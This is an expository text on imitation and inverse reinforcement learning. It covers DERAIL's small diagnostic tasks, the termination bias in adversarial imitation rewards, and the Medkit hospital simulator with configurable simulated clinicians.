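In theory, a wrong β can be harmless because it may only rescale the reward, as it did for the fruit-world learner that inferred a value of 5 for an apple. Villin and colleagues add that the learner's candidate rewards must include the rescaled one. A learner that chooses from a fixed list of rewards may therefore be unable to compensate for the wrong β, and one that can may still be overconfident when it has only five demonstrations. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators whose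 behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, but not to a myopic demonstrator whose behaviour fits only a very different reward.

A single β also implies that a person is equally careful about everything. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup may watch the cup's angle closely and forget about its distance from a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature of the reward its own β. When the person seems to have neglected some features in the first demonstrations, the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on those features. It then assumes a high β for those features and a low β for the rest, while the underlying reward stays the same. This works only if the person pays attention to the features the robot asked about.

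Kim and colleagues' feasible-set method doesn't use β. It still makes a normative assumption, because it limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best return, which rules out a demonstrator who is trying to do badly. The maximum-entropy learner that it beat in the portal grid fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator, so the result doesn't show how the method would compare with a learner that fitted β or one that was given the portals each demonstrator had missed.

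## DERAIL's small tasks for isolating one fault at a time

In the experiments on planning biases, a low score could come from a wrong model of the bias or from a neural network that planned badly. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of tasks in which a low score has fewer possible causes. They compare the tasks to unit tests, which programmers write to check single parts of a program.

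DERAIL's tasks follow three design criteria: isolation, parsimony and coverage. Each task should test one capability or check for one known fault, and be as simple as possible so that many algorithms can attempt it and experimenters can repeat it often. Together, the tasks should cover a wide range of abilities and faults.

The demonstrator is optimal in every task. Freire and colleagues computed its policy by value iteration in tasks with discrete states and wrote it by hand in the others. They scored each learner by its true return, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

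### A risky shortcut

RiskyPath has four states. The safe path leads from the start through a middle state to the goal. A shortcut leads from the start to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half. The goal gives a reward of 1, the trap gives −100, and the other two states give 0. The shortcut therefore yields −49.5 on average, while the safe path always yields 1.

The agent stays in the goal or the trap until the episode ends, so these rewards repeat. If an episode covers five states, including the start, the returns are:

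| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| Safe path: start, middle, goal, goal, goal | 3 |
| Lucky shortcut: start, goal, goal, goal, goal | 4 |
| Unlucky shortcut: start, trap, trap, trap, trap | −400 |

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(return), which is reasonable only in a deterministic environment. In RiskyPath, this assumption makes a successful shortcut e⁴/e³ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the safe path. A failed shortcut counts as a separate trajectory, as if the demonstrator could choose whether the shortcut succeeds. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcome reduces the ratio only to 1.4.

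A learner with this model can't properly explain a demonstrator that always takes the safe path. Suppose the recovered reward depends only on the state and is d higher in the goal than in the middle state. The lucky shortcut spends one more step in the goal and one fewer in the middle than the safe path does, so its return is d higher. Waiting one extra step in the middle lowers the return by d. The exp(return) formula therefore makes the lucky shortcut more likely than the safe path if d is positive, and makes waiting more likely if d is negative. Lowering the trap's reward doesn't help, because it affects only the unlucky trajectory.

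Maximum *causal* entropy inverse reinforcement learning corrects this. It models a demonstrator that chooses an action before knowing the outcome, so it averages over the outcomes before applying the softmax formula. Under the true reward, the shortcut is worth (4 − 400)/2 = −198, and the model assigns it a probability near zero. In the tests, the older method did poorly on RiskyPath and the causal version did well. The other algorithms avoided the problem because they process individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

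### Ending the episode early

Two further tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for termination bias, a tendency to end episodes early or prolong them regardless of what the demonstrator does. The agent moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, and it can end the episode early by leaving from the second state. The reward is 1 per step in EarlyTerm+ and −1 per step in EarlyTerm−, so the optimal demonstrator stays for all ten steps in the first task and leaves as soon as it can in the second.

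| Policy | Average steps | Score on EarlyTerm+ | Score on EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves as soon as possible | 2 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Random | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never leaves | 10 | 1 | −3.3 |

(Freire and colleagues report scores below −1 as −1.)

Adversarial imitation is prone to this bias because of how it turns the classifier's output into a reward. Let D be the probability the classifier gives that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Three formulas are common:

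| Reward | Possible sign | Value when D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.69 |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 |

Most implementations assign zero reward after an episode ends. Suppose an untrained classifier always outputs 0.5. With the reward −log(1 − D), staying for ten steps gives a total of 6.9, while leaving after two gives 1.4. So the learner stays and gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+, although it has learned nothing from the demonstrator. With log D, each step's reward is negative, so the learner leaves early and gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm−.

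Freire and colleagues found this pattern in three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known adversarial method. Two of them matched the demonstrator on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A researcher who ran only one task could have judged the same implementation excellent or useless, depending on the task.

The two tasks adapt an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showing that the bias can remain after the classifier has been trained. The demonstrator walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. An ideal classifier gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return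 of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour has a return of 2.44, because the learner receives the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried a classifier that always output 0.5 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Episodes normally end when the robot falls, so the learner could collect more reward just by staying upright. It reached about a third of the demonstrator's return and did better than behavioural cloning, without seeing any demonstrations.

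They fix this by learning a reward for the time after the episode ends. They add an artificial final state to the demonstrator's and the learner's records, and the classifier scores it like any other state. If the reward in the final state is 0.69 per step and γ is 0.99, finishing is worth about 69 more, which makes the detour unattractive. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, using demonstrations from people in virtual reality. Their method quickly learned the task with the final state, while a learner using −log(1 − D) without it failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

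### The other tasks

Four of the remaining tasks show how varied the set is:

- NoisyObs is a five-by-five grid in which the learner must go from a corner to the centre. It sees its two coordinates and 20 random numbers, and has to ignore the random ones.
- Parabola asks the learner to trace a randomly drawn curve by choosing how far to move up or down at each step.
- Sort asks it to put four random numbers in order by swapping pairs.
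- InitShift is a small tree with a reward at each leaf. The demonstrator starts at the root and always goes right, to a leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right earns −1.

The demonstrations in InitShift don't show which of the learner's two leaves is better, so a low score on this task reflects missing information rather than a bug. Algorithms that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because the demonstrator always moved right. Those that learned a reward for states alone were closer to random. Only learning from comparisons between the learner's own trajectories succeeded.

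### Comparing algorithms and implementations

Freire and colleagues ran behavioural cloning, GAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the two maximum-entropy methods and a method that learns from trajectory comparisons. For reference, they also trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the true reward. Each algorithm ran with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, and those learning from demonstrations received the same number of demonstrated steps. The maximum-entropy methods could run only on the small discrete tasks.

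Behavioural cloning tended to be either close to optimal or close to random. It was close to optimal on NoisyObs, on a task that required comparing sums of 25 numbers, and on one that required finding a goal in a large grid, but close to random on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues suggest that behavioural cloning generalises less well to new states than methods that learn a reward. The large grid also required generalising, but they think this was easier because its states and actions were discrete. Compounding errors may also contribute on Parabola, because the demonstrator never leaves the curve and so never shows how to return to it.

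Implementations of the same algorithm sometimes differed as much as different algorithms did. One version of GAIL scored well below the other two on four tasks. On Parabola, one version of AIRL scored close to the demonstrator and another scored worse than random, but the second did better than the first at finding the goal in the large grid. Freire and colleagues mostly used each implementation's default settings without tuning them, so some of these gaps may come from settings rather than errors in the code.

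A method can get a perfect score by chance. In EarlyTerm, the comparison-based method compared only segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward. The comparisons gave it no information, so it kept its random initial reward. It still matched the demonstrator on some seeds but did no better than random on others.

### What a pass or a failure predicts

The tasks are much better for finding out why an algorithm fails than for predicting how well it will perform elsewhere. If an algorithm succeeds on EarlyTerm+ and fails on EarlyTerm−, the sign of its reward is the obvious thing to check, whereas a low score on a simulated robot could have dozens of explanations.

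Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, tested a later version of one of the code libraries used in DERAIL on five simulated robots. The library's AIRL had been one of the best performers on the small tasks, but on a four-legged ant it scored −110, compared with −356 for a random policy and 2,408 for the demonstrator. The original AIRL paper reported good results on a modified ant, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the low score. Behavioural cloning had failed on Parabola, a small continuous task, but it reached 84 to 99 percent of the demonstrator's return on the five larger robot tasks when scored as in DERAIL.

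DERAIL also doesn't test how learners handle human-like behaviour. Its demonstrators make no mistakes and have none of the biases described in the previous section, so a learner that assumes optimal behaviour is always right about the demonstrator in these tasks.

### Fixed-length episodes

Freire and colleagues released their tasks in seals, a toolkit that also includes modified versions of standard benchmarks. These versions remove clues about the reward, such as episode endings and scores in the observations. In the robot tasks, for example, an episode continues after a robot falls over. A later update, listed in HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, hides the score in seven Atari games.

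The documentation of the imitation library explains why learning a reward for the final state isn't enough. CartPole ends when a pole falls over, and MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a learner can solve either task from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy lets every algorithm use the information in when an episode ends equally, but doesn't remove that information. By default, the library therefore doesn't allow GAIL, AIRL or the comparison-based method to train on variable-length episodes. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps.

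In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for simulated robots but let the length vary in three simple arcade games, where fixing it hurt performance badly. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think the AIRL agent received mostly negative rewards in the games and so learned to end them early.

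A search that used a language model to find a better reward formula selected one whose reward is always between 0 and 1. Its lead over AIRL on the games could therefore be partly due to termination bias. Its lead over GAIL needs another explanation, since GAIL's reward is never negative either.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* that when a crash ends the episode, negative rewards can lead simulated drivers to crash or leave the road as soon as possible. Earlier work countered this by adding 5 to every reward. But a better classifier recognises simulated driving more easily and gives it lower rewards, so with a fixed bonus, drivers trained with that classifier have less reason to avoid crashing. A comparison of two classifiers would then partly measure this difference in incentive. Konstantinidis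 and colleagues instead adjust the bonus after each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. This makes comparisons fairer, though it deliberately adds an incentive to survive that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

The bias can appear even when the learned reward is zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop a robot that is about to go wrong. The robot also has an incentive to stay close to an earlier policy, and it loses that benefit when the episode ends. When the researchers treated a stop as a true ending, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though they had set the reward for interventions to zero. They now treat a stop as a break in the recording, so the learner still counts the estimated value of the next state.

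Language models can have a similar problem when the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in an answer. Each extra word adds zero or less, which favours stopping early. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that a reference model gives to each word.

### Shared code and settings

To reduce differences between implementations, the imitation library provides seven algorithms with a common interface. Automated tests cover 98 percent of its code, and Gleave and colleagues checked the algorithms against earlier results. Without these precautions, a researcher can compare a new method with a badly implemented old one and report an improvement that isn't real.

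Even when methods share code, researchers still have to choose the settings. Chirra and colleagues gave every method the same settings and changed only the reward formula. In a separate test, they varied the classifier's regularisation, which limits how closely it fits the data, and GAIL's average score on the three games ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Changing the reward formula made a much smaller difference. With the regularisation used in their main experiments, GAIL scored 0.73 and the new formula 0.85.

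Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, also used common implementations, seeds and data. Their benchmark, Labyrinth, consists of small mazes in which the optimal action is known in every state, with different mazes for training and testing. They argue that older benchmarks change too little between training and testing. In MountainCar, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it in 100 new episodes, regardless of the state. The average return was −104.9, above the −110 needed to count as solving the task.

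Six imitation methods succeeded in 4 to 75 percent of the five-by-five training mazes, but in at most 5 percent of the test mazes. Behavioural cloning's success rate in the test mazes rose from 2 to 34 percent when it trained ten times as long, and reached 53 percent with a larger network. Much of its initial failure was therefore due to short training and a smaller network. The comparison doesn't show how much the other five methods would have gained from the same changes.

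## A hospital simulator with adjustable clinicians

DERAIL's worlds are tiny and its demonstrators never make mistakes. The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment, or Medkit, is a free Python package that is closer to a real hospital. Its simulated patients resemble those in real records, and the experimenter sets how much the simulated clinician remembers, notices and wavers. Chan and colleagues built it to test both methods that try to explain how people decide and methods that only predict what they will do.

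Medkit simulates two groups of patients. The ward patients are modelled on 6,321 people who stayed on the general medicine floor of a California hospital between 2013 and 2016. Staff measured them about every four hours, and the average stay was nine days. Each simulated patient has 8 fixed features, such as age or existing illnesses, and 35 readings that change over time. The clinician makes up to three yes-or-no decisions about oxygen devices, so there are at most eight possible actions. The intensive-care patients are modelled on 23,106 people treated in Amsterdam. Their simulation moves in one-hour steps, and the clinician's decisions also cover ventilation and antibiotics.

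### Separate models for the patient and the clinician

Let x_s be a patient's fixed features, x_t the readings at step t, and y_t the treatment at step t. Medkit gives a whole record the probability

p = P(x_s) P(x_1 | x_s) Π_{t≥2} P(x_t | f(x_1…x_{t−1}, y_1…y_{t−1})) × Q(y_1 | x_s, x_1) Π_{t≥2} Q(y_t | g(x_1…x_t, y_1…y_{t−1}))

The P terms describe the patient and the Q terms describe the clinician. The function f selects the parts of the past that affect the patient's next readings, and g selects the parts that affect the clinician's next decision.

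The logarithm of this product is the sum of a patient part and a clinician part, so an experimenter can fit each part to the real records separately. The experimenter can then replace Q and leave P unchanged, as with the simpler factorisation described earlier. Most generators of artificial medical records don't allow this. They model a treatment as one more reading and learn to produce everything together, so they have no separate clinician to replace.

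Swapping the clinician still changes the patients' readings, because the readings respond to treatment. A clinician who never gives oxygen will see more patients with low oxygen. If a learner does worse with one clinician than with another, the cause may be the difference in policy or the difference in the mix of patients. The experimenter can separate the two by querying both clinicians' policies on the same histories, which is easy when the clinicians are programs.

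### The clinician's settings

All of Medkit's built-in clinicians have the form

Q(y | history) = Σ_i w_i exp(β_i q_i(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(β_i q_i(y′))

where q_i(y) is the score that clinician i gives to treatment y after looking at some part of the history. The experimenter can change five things.

**Structure** is the kind of rule that produces the scores. It can be a neural network trained to mimic the real clinicians, or something simpler such as a decision tree, the form medical guidelines often take. A tree that checks oxygen before breathing rate can lead to the same treatment for every patient as one that checks them in the opposite order, so comparing a recovered tree with the true one shouldn't penalize the learner for such a difference.

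**Markovianity** is the shortest look-back that gives the same result as the full history:

min { i : g(x_{t−i}…x_t, y_{t−1−i}…y_{t−1}) = g(x_1…x_t, y_1…y_{t−1}) }

On the ward, a look-back of 6 covers about a day. This formula includes the previous treatment even when i = 0, so a clinician who repeats the last treatment has a look-back of 0, although their choice doesn't depend on the current readings. The formula also requires exact equality, so a clinician who gives a tiny weight to a reading from a week ago has a look-back of about 42 steps, even if that reading hardly ever changes a decision. If the clinician is a neural network that receives the last five steps, five is only an upper limit on its look-back, because the network may have learned to ignore some of them.

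The setting for **bounded rationality** masks some of the variables, and the measure is the share that remains:

rationality = dim X′ / dim X

Here X is the space of all the changing readings and X′ is the part the clinician uses. A ward clinician who ignores 7 of the 35 readings scores 0.8. The measure is crude because it doesn't account for how much each reading matters. A clinician who ignores only the most important reading scores 0.97, while one who ignores 20 useless readings scores 0.43 but decides just as well as before.

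**Consistency** is the inverse temperature β. Suppose a clinician with β = 1 gives oxygen to a certain patient 80 percent of the time. With β = 2 this rises to 94 percent, and with β = 0.5 it falls to 67 percent. The softmax formula is the same as in the gridworlds, where the scores are expected returns, so actions that greatly reduce the return are rare. Here the scores can instead come from a network trained to mimic clinicians, which gives high scores to common treatments. Lowering β then makes uncommon treatments more frequent, whether or not they harm the patient.

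**Variation in practice** comes from the weights w_i, which are positive and add up to 1. Hospital records usually contain many people's decisions, and the weights set how much each simulated clinician contributes.

### Two clinicians who never agree

As written, the formula mixes the clinicians at every decision. This suits a team that discusses each step, but many patients mostly see one doctor, and the difference greatly affects a learner.

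Suppose one clinician always treats and the other never does, each has a weight of one half, and every patient needs ten decisions. If the simulator picks a clinician at random for every decision, each decision is a fair coin toss. If it instead picks one clinician at random for the patient's whole stay, the first decision determines the other nine.

| | Mixed at every decision | One clinician per patient |
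|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions to treat | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that all ten decisions agree | 0.2% | 100% |
| Best accuracy after the first decision | 50% | 100% |
| Lowest expected cross-entropy for ten decisions | 6.93 nats | 0.69 nats |

Each of these clinicians has a Markov policy, since neither looks at the history. But the pooled policy with one clinician per patient is non-Markov, because an observer who doesn't know which clinician is in charge can infer it from the earlier decisions. The fruit-world demonstrator who tosses one coin and sticks with the result has the same policy. A learner that sees only the current readings gets 50 percent in both columns, unless the readings reveal the earlier treatments.

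The previous decision is enough here only because the clinicians are so extreme. Suppose one treats 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. After the sequence "treat, treat, don't treat", the odds are 9 to 1 that the patient has the first clinician, so the chance of treatment at the next step is 82 percent. A learner that uses only the last decision would predict 18 percent. The exact prediction depends on how many times the patient has been treated and not treated since admission, so the pooled policy depends on the whole history even though neither clinician's policy does.

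Mixing at every decision makes it impossible to recover the individual clinicians from the data, because a weighted average of policies is itself a policy. The coin-toss record could come from the two extreme clinicians, from a pair who treat 75 and 25 percent of the time, or from a single clinician with β = 0. All three give every sequence of decisions the same probability. With one clinician per patient, the three cases can be distinguished, because the share of patients treated at both of the first two steps would be 50 percent for the extreme pair, 31 percent for the milder pair and 25 percent for the single clinician.

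Medkit users can assign one clinician to each patient by generating a separate batch of patients for each clinician and pooling the batches. Tests of whether a method can detect differences between clinicians should use this setup, because mixing clinicians at every decision removes those differences from the data.

### The patient's settings

Medkit includes four models of how patients change. All four draw a patient's fixed features and first readings from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. They differ in how they produce later readings.

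T-Force is a recurrent neural network that predicts the next readings directly from the history. The Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN) does the same but corrects for the fact that sicker patients tend to get more treatment. In the other two models, the readings depend on a hidden state of the patient. In the customised state-space model (CSS), this state is one of a limited number of disease stages. In the sequential variational autoencoder (SVAE), it is a list of continuous numbers, which allows diseases to develop gradually but is harder to interpret.

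CSS gives the experimenter the most control, since they can set both the number of stages and how far back the disease "remembers". If z_t is the stage at step t, then

P(z_t | past) = Σ_{t′<t} α_{t′} M_{y_t′}(z_{t′}, z_t)

where M_y is a table of the chances of moving between stages under treatment y, and the weights α add up to 1. Suppose the untreated chance of being in the "deteriorating" stage next is 10 percent from "stable" and 60 percent from "deteriorating". A patient is stable now but was deteriorating one step earlier. With all the weight on the present, the chance of deteriorating next is 10 percent. With a weight of 0.7 on the present and 0.3 on the step before, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 percent.

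When the patient's stage is hidden, a clinician has reason to consider earlier readings even if all the weight is on the present. Six normal readings in a row suggest that the patient is stable, whereas a single one may be a fluke.

The models also include randomness. T-Force, for example, predicts an average and a spread for each continuous reading and a probability for each yes-or-no reading, then draws each one independently. The amount of noise comes from the hospital records, whereas in the fruit world the experimenter chose ε directly.

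### Variables only the clinician can see

A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey without anyone writing it down. If that unrecorded detail affects both the treatment and the patient's outcome, it is a hidden confounder. Medkit reproduces this by generating the patient and the decisions from all the variables, then deleting some of those variables from the data the learner receives.

Chan and colleagues measure hidden confounding with the same formula they use for bounded rationality, the share of variables that remain visible, so a higher share means less confounding. But a clinician with bounded rationality misses something that is in the record, while under hidden confounding, the record available to the learner lacks something the clinician used.

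Suppose a single clinician always treats severe cases and never treats mild ones, and half of the patients are severe throughout. If the record omits severity and nothing else in it reveals severity, the decisions look exactly like those of the two extreme clinicians with one assigned to each patient. They also look like those of one clinician who chooses at random on each patient's first day and never reconsiders. Only the experimenter who built the simulation can tell which of the three produced the record.

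Unrecorded variables can also distort the simulator itself, because its patient models come from real records. Suppose severe patients deteriorate 40 percent of the time with treatment and 60 percent without, and mild ones 5 percent with treatment and 10 percent without. The real clinicians treated only the severe patients. If nobody recorded severity, the data show that 40 percent of treated patients deteriorated and only 10 percent of untreated ones. A model fitted to these data gets the effect of treatment backwards:

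| New clinician | Deterioration according to the model | True deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Always treats | 40% | 22.5% |
| Never treats | 10% | 35% |

The factorisation doesn't prevent this, because it lets an experimenter swap the clinician but doesn't guarantee that the simulated patients will respond as real ones would. CRN is meant to correct for this kind of bias by balancing the recorded histories of patients who got different treatments, but it can't adjust for factors that nobody recorded.

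A wrong patient model does limited damage to a test of imitation, because the experimenter still knows the clinician's policy exactly and the learner still has to recover it from the clinician's choices. It does more damage if someone uses the results to judge how hard the problem would be in a real hospital, or which treatments are better.

### Adding a reward

Medkit has no built-in reward, so testing inverse reinforcement learning takes some extra work. The package's documentation describes a live mode in which the user chooses a treatment, receives the patient's next readings and repeats. The user writes a function that turns these readings and treatments into a reward, such as 1 for every hour with normal oxygen levels minus 0.2 for every hour of treatment. They then find a policy for that reward by Q-learning, which updates its estimate of a treatment's value after every step:

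Q(h, y) ← Q(h, y) + a [R + γ max_y′ Q(h′, y′) − Q(h, y)]

Here h is the history before the treatment, h′ is the history after it, R is the reward just received, and a is a small step size. Dozens of changing readings produce far too many histories for a table, so a neural network has to estimate Q. The user then adds the resulting policy to Medkit and runs the rest of the test as in a gridworld.

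A hand calculation shows what such a test could reveal. Suppose a normal hour adds v to the reward and an hour of oxygen subtracts c, with true values v = 1 and c = 0.2. Oxygen has no lasting effects, and there are two equally common groups of patients. In the first group, oxygen raises the chance of a normal hour from 50 to 80 percent, so treating gives an advantage of 0.3v − c = 0.1. In the second, it raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent, an advantage of 0.4v − c = 0.2. A softmax clinician with β = 5 treats 62 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second.

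Given β and the effects of oxygen, a learner can infer the advantages of 0.1 and 0.2. The first group alone doesn't determine v and c, because v = 2 and c = 0.5 would fit it equally well. Both groups together give two equations in two unknowns, so the learner finds the correct values.

If the clinician overlooks the variable that distinguishes the groups, they act on the average advantage of 0.15 and treat 68 percent of patients in each group. A learner that assumes the clinician uses every variable has to solve 0.3v − c = 0.15 and 0.4v − c = 0.15. The only solution is v = 0 and c = −0.15. The learner therefore infers that the clinician places no value on recovery and values giving oxygen for its own sake, even though it predicts the clinician's choices perfectly. An experimenter can produce this error in Medkit by changing only the masking setting.

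Q-learning with a neural network finds only an approximately optimal policy, so a learner that assumes an optimal clinician is slightly wrong. The experimenter could mistake the resulting errors for a fault in the learner, as with the imperfect planning networks described earlier. Q-learning also tries treatments that real clinicians avoided, and the patient model has little data for predicting their effects. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual treatment is very effective, the "optimal" clinician will prescribe it constantly.

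### What Chan and colleagues tried

Chan and colleagues describe this procedure but don't report an experiment that recovers a reward. Their main demonstration varies the clinician's consistency and compares four ways of imitating them:

- Behavioural cloning.
- RCAL, which adds a penalty that pushes most of the rewards implied by the learner's scores towards zero.
- ValueDICE, a version of adversarial imitation that needs no access to the environment.
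- EDM, which tries to correct partly for the fact that cloning ignores which states the learner would reach by itself.

All four methods used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They all got worse as the clinician became less consistent, and their ranking changed. Behavioural cloning was slightly behind the others when the clinician was consistent, but did best on average when the clinician was least consistent.

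Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the more complicated algorithms aren't robust to inconsistent clinicians. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't show why those algorithms fell behind. ValueDICE, for example, was designed for continuous actions and had to be adapted to choose among a few treatments, which may have hurt its performance. Measuring each learner's KL divergence from the true policy would help separate its errors from the clinician's randomness.

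The Bayesian method in the Acrobot comparison described earlier infers a reward, but its score on the hospital data measured only how well it predicted treatments.

In the last demonstration, Chan and colleagues do check a recovered quantity against the truth. They trained a linear classifier on simulated records and compared its weights with those of the clinician's actual policy, to see whether it had found which variables mattered most. They call this a toy example, and it is an easy case because the classifier has the same form as the clinician's policy. Even so, only the relative sizes of the weights are meaningful if β is unknown. Also, if two readings nearly always rise and fall together, a classifier can put the weight on the wrong one and still predict almost every decision.

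### How realistic the records are

Chan and colleagues checked the simulated ward patients with two scores common in research on artificial data, both of which also appear in *Time Series Generative Adversarial Networks*. For the predictive score, they trained a network on simulated records and measured its AUC on real ones. For the discriminative score, they trained a classifier to tell simulated records from real ones, which should be harder when the simulation is better.

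The main text describes the discriminative score as an AUC as well, but the appendix defines it as the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half:

discriminative score = |accuracy − 0.5|

The scores are all below 0.5, so they make sense only under the appendix's definition. Under that definition, 0 means the classifier can do no better than guess, and 0.5 means it is always right (or always wrong).

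| Score | Possible treatments | T-Force | CRN | CSS | SVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, higher is better | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | 4 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | 8 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Discriminative, lower is better | 2 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| | 4 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| | 8 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding 0.5 to the scores in the lower rows gives the classifier's accuracy, which was about 90 percent for T-Force's patients and about 70 to 75 percent for those of the other three models. With a test set of this size, chance alone would give a score of only about 0.03, so even the best model's patients are clearly distinguishable from real ones. The classifier was also a small network trained on just 200 records, half of them real, and a larger one with more data would probably do better.

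Chan and colleagues say the scores show that the simulated patients aren't unrepresentative, which is fair for three of the models but too favorable for T-Force. The predictive scores are more encouraging, but the table doesn't give the score of a network trained on real records, so it is hard to tell how much the simulation lowers the scores. Some of the reduction may come from the privacy protection, which limits how much any single patient can influence the models.

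They also point out that Medkit isn't meant to replace real data, and that changing the clinician will make the simulated records less realistic. The table shows how closely the simulation resembles the hospital that supplied the records. It can't show how realistic the simulation is with a clinician who ignores half of the readings, because nobody has records of how those patients would have fared under one.

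### Recovering the settings

Chan and colleagues say they aim to judge algorithms by how well they recover the clinician's parameters. Their demonstrations test recovery of the linear weights, but otherwise mostly measure how well the learner predicts treatments. None tests whether a learner can recover β, the look-back, the overlooked variables or the mixture of clinicians.

These tests would be cheap to run, since the experimenter already knows the answers. For consistency, one could generate records from the same clinician at β = 0.5, 1 and 2, and check whether the learner's estimates double each time. (The ratio is the right target because the scale of the scores is arbitrary.) But the examples above suggest that many learners would fail for reasons that better predictions wouldn't fix:

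| Setting to recover | What else could produce the same choices |
|---|---|
| Look-back | A hidden variable, or several clinicians with one per patient |
| Overlooked variables | A clinician who uses a variable, when another reading carries the same information |
| β | A hidden variable, or a mixture of clinicians |
| Mixture of clinicians | One clinician who is less consistent, if the mixing happens at every decision |

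Some of these pairs cannot be separated with any amount of data from one scenario, so a low score on them would reflect the test more than the learner. Others become separable once the experimenter changes something. For instance, if the look-back seems to shrink when a deleted variable is restored to the record, the hidden variable was responsible for at least part of the apparent look-back. A useful benchmark would identify which settings a learner could recover in principle before ranking the learners on them.

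### Whether other medical simulators let you set the clinician

Most medical simulators exist to train a better clinician, so their designers have had less reason to make the demonstrator adjustable. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas) models sepsis patients with 716 states and 25 treatments, and rewards only survival. It provides a single clinician policy, estimated by counting how often real clinicians chose each treatment in each state. Users have to build any other demonstrator themselves, but this is easier than in Medkit because the transition probabilities are available as tables and value iteration can solve for the best policy exactly.

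In the simulator, the estimated clinician's patients survive 78 percent of the time, the same as with random treatment, while the optimal policy achieves 88 percent. Random treatment is fairly sensible here because Choudhary and colleagues left out treatments that the real clinicians rarely used. Even so, it would be wrong for an inverse reinforcement learning method to assume that the estimated clinician comes close to maximising survival.

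EpiCare, by Grosenick and two co-authors, simulates longer courses of care. They use it to compare five methods that learn treatment policies from existing records and five that estimate how well a policy would perform. Both kinds of method use records of the clinician's decisions as data, without trying to explain those decisions.

*MedGym* (2026) also generates records for learners, using patient models fitted to intensive-care data, and has a built-in reward. It describes only the diseases and treatment scenarios as configurable. Its comparison with other medical benchmarks covers timing and whether treatment is personalised, but not whether a user can choose the demonstrator's memory, attention or consistency.

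Real clinicians decide when to check on a patient again, and they usually come back sooner if they are worried. Medkit's clinicians never get to make this choice. In its intensive-care unit, everyone decides once an hour, so a learner can't use the timing of a visit as a clue to what the clinician was thinking. *MedGym* lets the time between decisions vary, and its learned policies generally did better when they could choose the interval, especially if they had only a few decisions to make.

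## Simulated diagnosis with known beliefs

Medkit's patients can have a hidden disease stage, but its built-in clinicians don't explicitly estimate how likely each stage is. A doctor who can't see whether a patient is ill may instead act on a belief, which is the probability the doctor assigns to each possible state. Medical records contain test results and decisions but not beliefs. If the doctor is a program, the experimenter knows the belief at every step and can check whether a learner recovers it.

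### Two doctors read the same test

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and a test gives the wrong result 40 percent of the time in both groups. After each result, the doctor can test again or stop and make a diagnosis. A negative result is 1.5 times as likely if the patient is healthy (60 percent) as if the patient is ill (40 percent), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the patient is healthy by 1.5. After one negative result, an unbiased doctor raises the probability that the patient is healthy from 50 to 60 percent.

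A second doctor gives the test too much weight, because they wrongly believe that it misses only 20 percent of ill patients. For this doctor, a negative result multiplies the odds by 60/20 = 3, which raises the belief from 50 to 75 percent. These are the two doctors' beliefs that the patient is healthy:

| Results so far | Unbiased doctor | Doctor who overweights the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
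| Positive | 40% | 33% |
| Negative | 60% | 75% |
| Negative, negative | 69% | 90% |
| Negative, positive | 50% | 60% |

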